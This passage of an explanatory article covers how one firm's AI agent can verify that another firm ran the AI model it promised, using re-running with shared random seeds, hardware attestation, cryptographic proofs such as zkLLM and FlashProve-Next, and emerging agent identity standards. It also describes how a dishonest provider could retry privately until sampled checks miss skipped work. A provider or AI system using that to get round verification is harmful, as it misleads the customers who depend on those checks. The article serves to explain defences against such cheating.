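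The checker can't just compare two answers, because tiny numerical differences can change a model's output. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on the same input with its usual randomness turned off. In their method, B and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The checker then runs B's answer through its own copy of the model and measures how far each token, or piece of text, departs from what the model would have chosen. When B runs the right model, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

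With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the promised model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which is cheaper to run. A second method needed only two tokens, but it required B to send compressed records of the model's internal calculations along with the answer.

Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it because the checker can process all of the text at once, a step called prefill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill is often three to five times as fast as generating text one token at a time. If checking takes between a fifth and a third as much compute as generating, auditing 4.5 per cent of answers adds about 1 per cent to the total compute.

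A mismatch doesn't show that B cheated. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Re-running the work could reveal such a fault, but A would still have to decide whether B was responsible and how severely to respond.

The checker also needs a copy of the model, the full prompt and the random seed. A customer of a company that keeps its models secret has none of these. One alternative is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that the customer must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain chips. Companies are nevertheless adding hardware checks to agent products. In *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls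 for AI agents*, Jadhav (2026) describes an Nvidia platform with optional hardware monitoring.

### Proof without a copy of the model

Cryptographic proofs let a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that binds the provider to that model. It then attaches a proof to an answer, which anyone can use to check that the committed model produced the answer.

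Producing such proofs takes a great deal of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, a system called zkLLM would need about 23 days to prepare its commitments and another 18 to produce the proof.

Newer systems are faster. According to Song, FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system, takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes for prefill. If B had to prove only a random 4.5 per cent of its answers, the average proving time per answer would fall to about three or four times the prefill time. Re-running the same share would add an average of less than a twentieth of the prefill time per answer.

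Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, lets the model run normally and then proves a random sample of the calculation. Producing one proof for a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, but checking an 8-megabyte proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

At the default sampling settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large substitutions, such as running a smaller model throughout. Reducing the share that can be skipped from one half to one tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, so each proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

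The check needs so many samples because a dishonest provider can try again in private. Ten random samples would have a 99.9 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped half the work. But the software uses the provider's own data to choose the samples, so a cheat could keep altering that data until the samples missed the skipped work. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, or about 18 billion billion. If an outside party chooses the random numbers and the customer accepts a somewhat weaker guarantee, 153 samples are enough.

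A lighter approach provides less mathematical certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares one such method with zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the lighter method took about 6 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and far less than a millisecond to reveal each sampled part. The lighter method's proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and its security depends on an assumption about how the internal calculations of different models differ.

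Even a perfect proof of computation covers only the computation. Song excludes the question of whether the information a model gets from outside tools is true. If a shipping database gives B's model month-old delivery times, B can prove that it ran the right model on them and still send A a useless file.

The table compares these methods.

| Method | What it can show | Main costs | What it can miss |
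| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed request | The sender controls a known key or address | Processing, and delay when fetching keys | A cheat returning under a new address |
| Verified owner | Which firm or person is responsible | Registration and loss of privacy | Bad work, or an order the owner never allowed |
| Deposit | The agent has money to lose | Money that its owner can't use elsewhere | Cheating that nobody detects |
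| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip is running | Special chips, and trust in their maker | False information given to the software |
| Re-running the work | The answer matches the promised model | A fifth to a third of the cost of generating it | Whether a mismatch was deliberate |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider holds a valid calculation by the promised model | 71 to 93 times the prefill time with FlashProve | False outside information, and small shortcuts if the proof uses samples |

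For A and B's daily files, signatures and a few comparisons with shipping companies would probably be enough. The expensive methods make more sense when one answer is worth a lot and A can't test it directly. ERC-8004's designers similarly intended customer ratings for low-value work, and attestation, proofs or re-running backed by deposits for high-value work. But Xiong and colleagues found that, as of 13 May 2026, the registry for these stronger checks was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains they studied.

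### Unfinished identity standards

Identity checks work best when many firms accept the same ones, but the standards for AI agents are still at an early stage. Meunier and Major's proposal is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists at least half a dozen other bodies working on related problems, though with less duplication than one might expect.

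What an agent's name should refer to is still unsettled. Flanagan reports that participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. The choice affects how safely A can forgive. If a bad record belongs to the software, one firm's faulty copy could damage the reputation of every firm that uses the same program, but if it belongs to the running copy, B can escape the record by starting another copy. Attaching the record to the responsible firm would avoid both problems, but this requires a verified owner as well as a signature.

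The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on such questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used sign-in standards, told NIST in March that the identity and access infrastructure that agents depend on was still maturing. In August, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) said the government had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity across its agencies.

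*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, a project to demonstrate the technology was still being planned. The project may not help A much at first. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that it isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may be. Until they are, firms whose agents trade with strangers will have to agree on their own checks.
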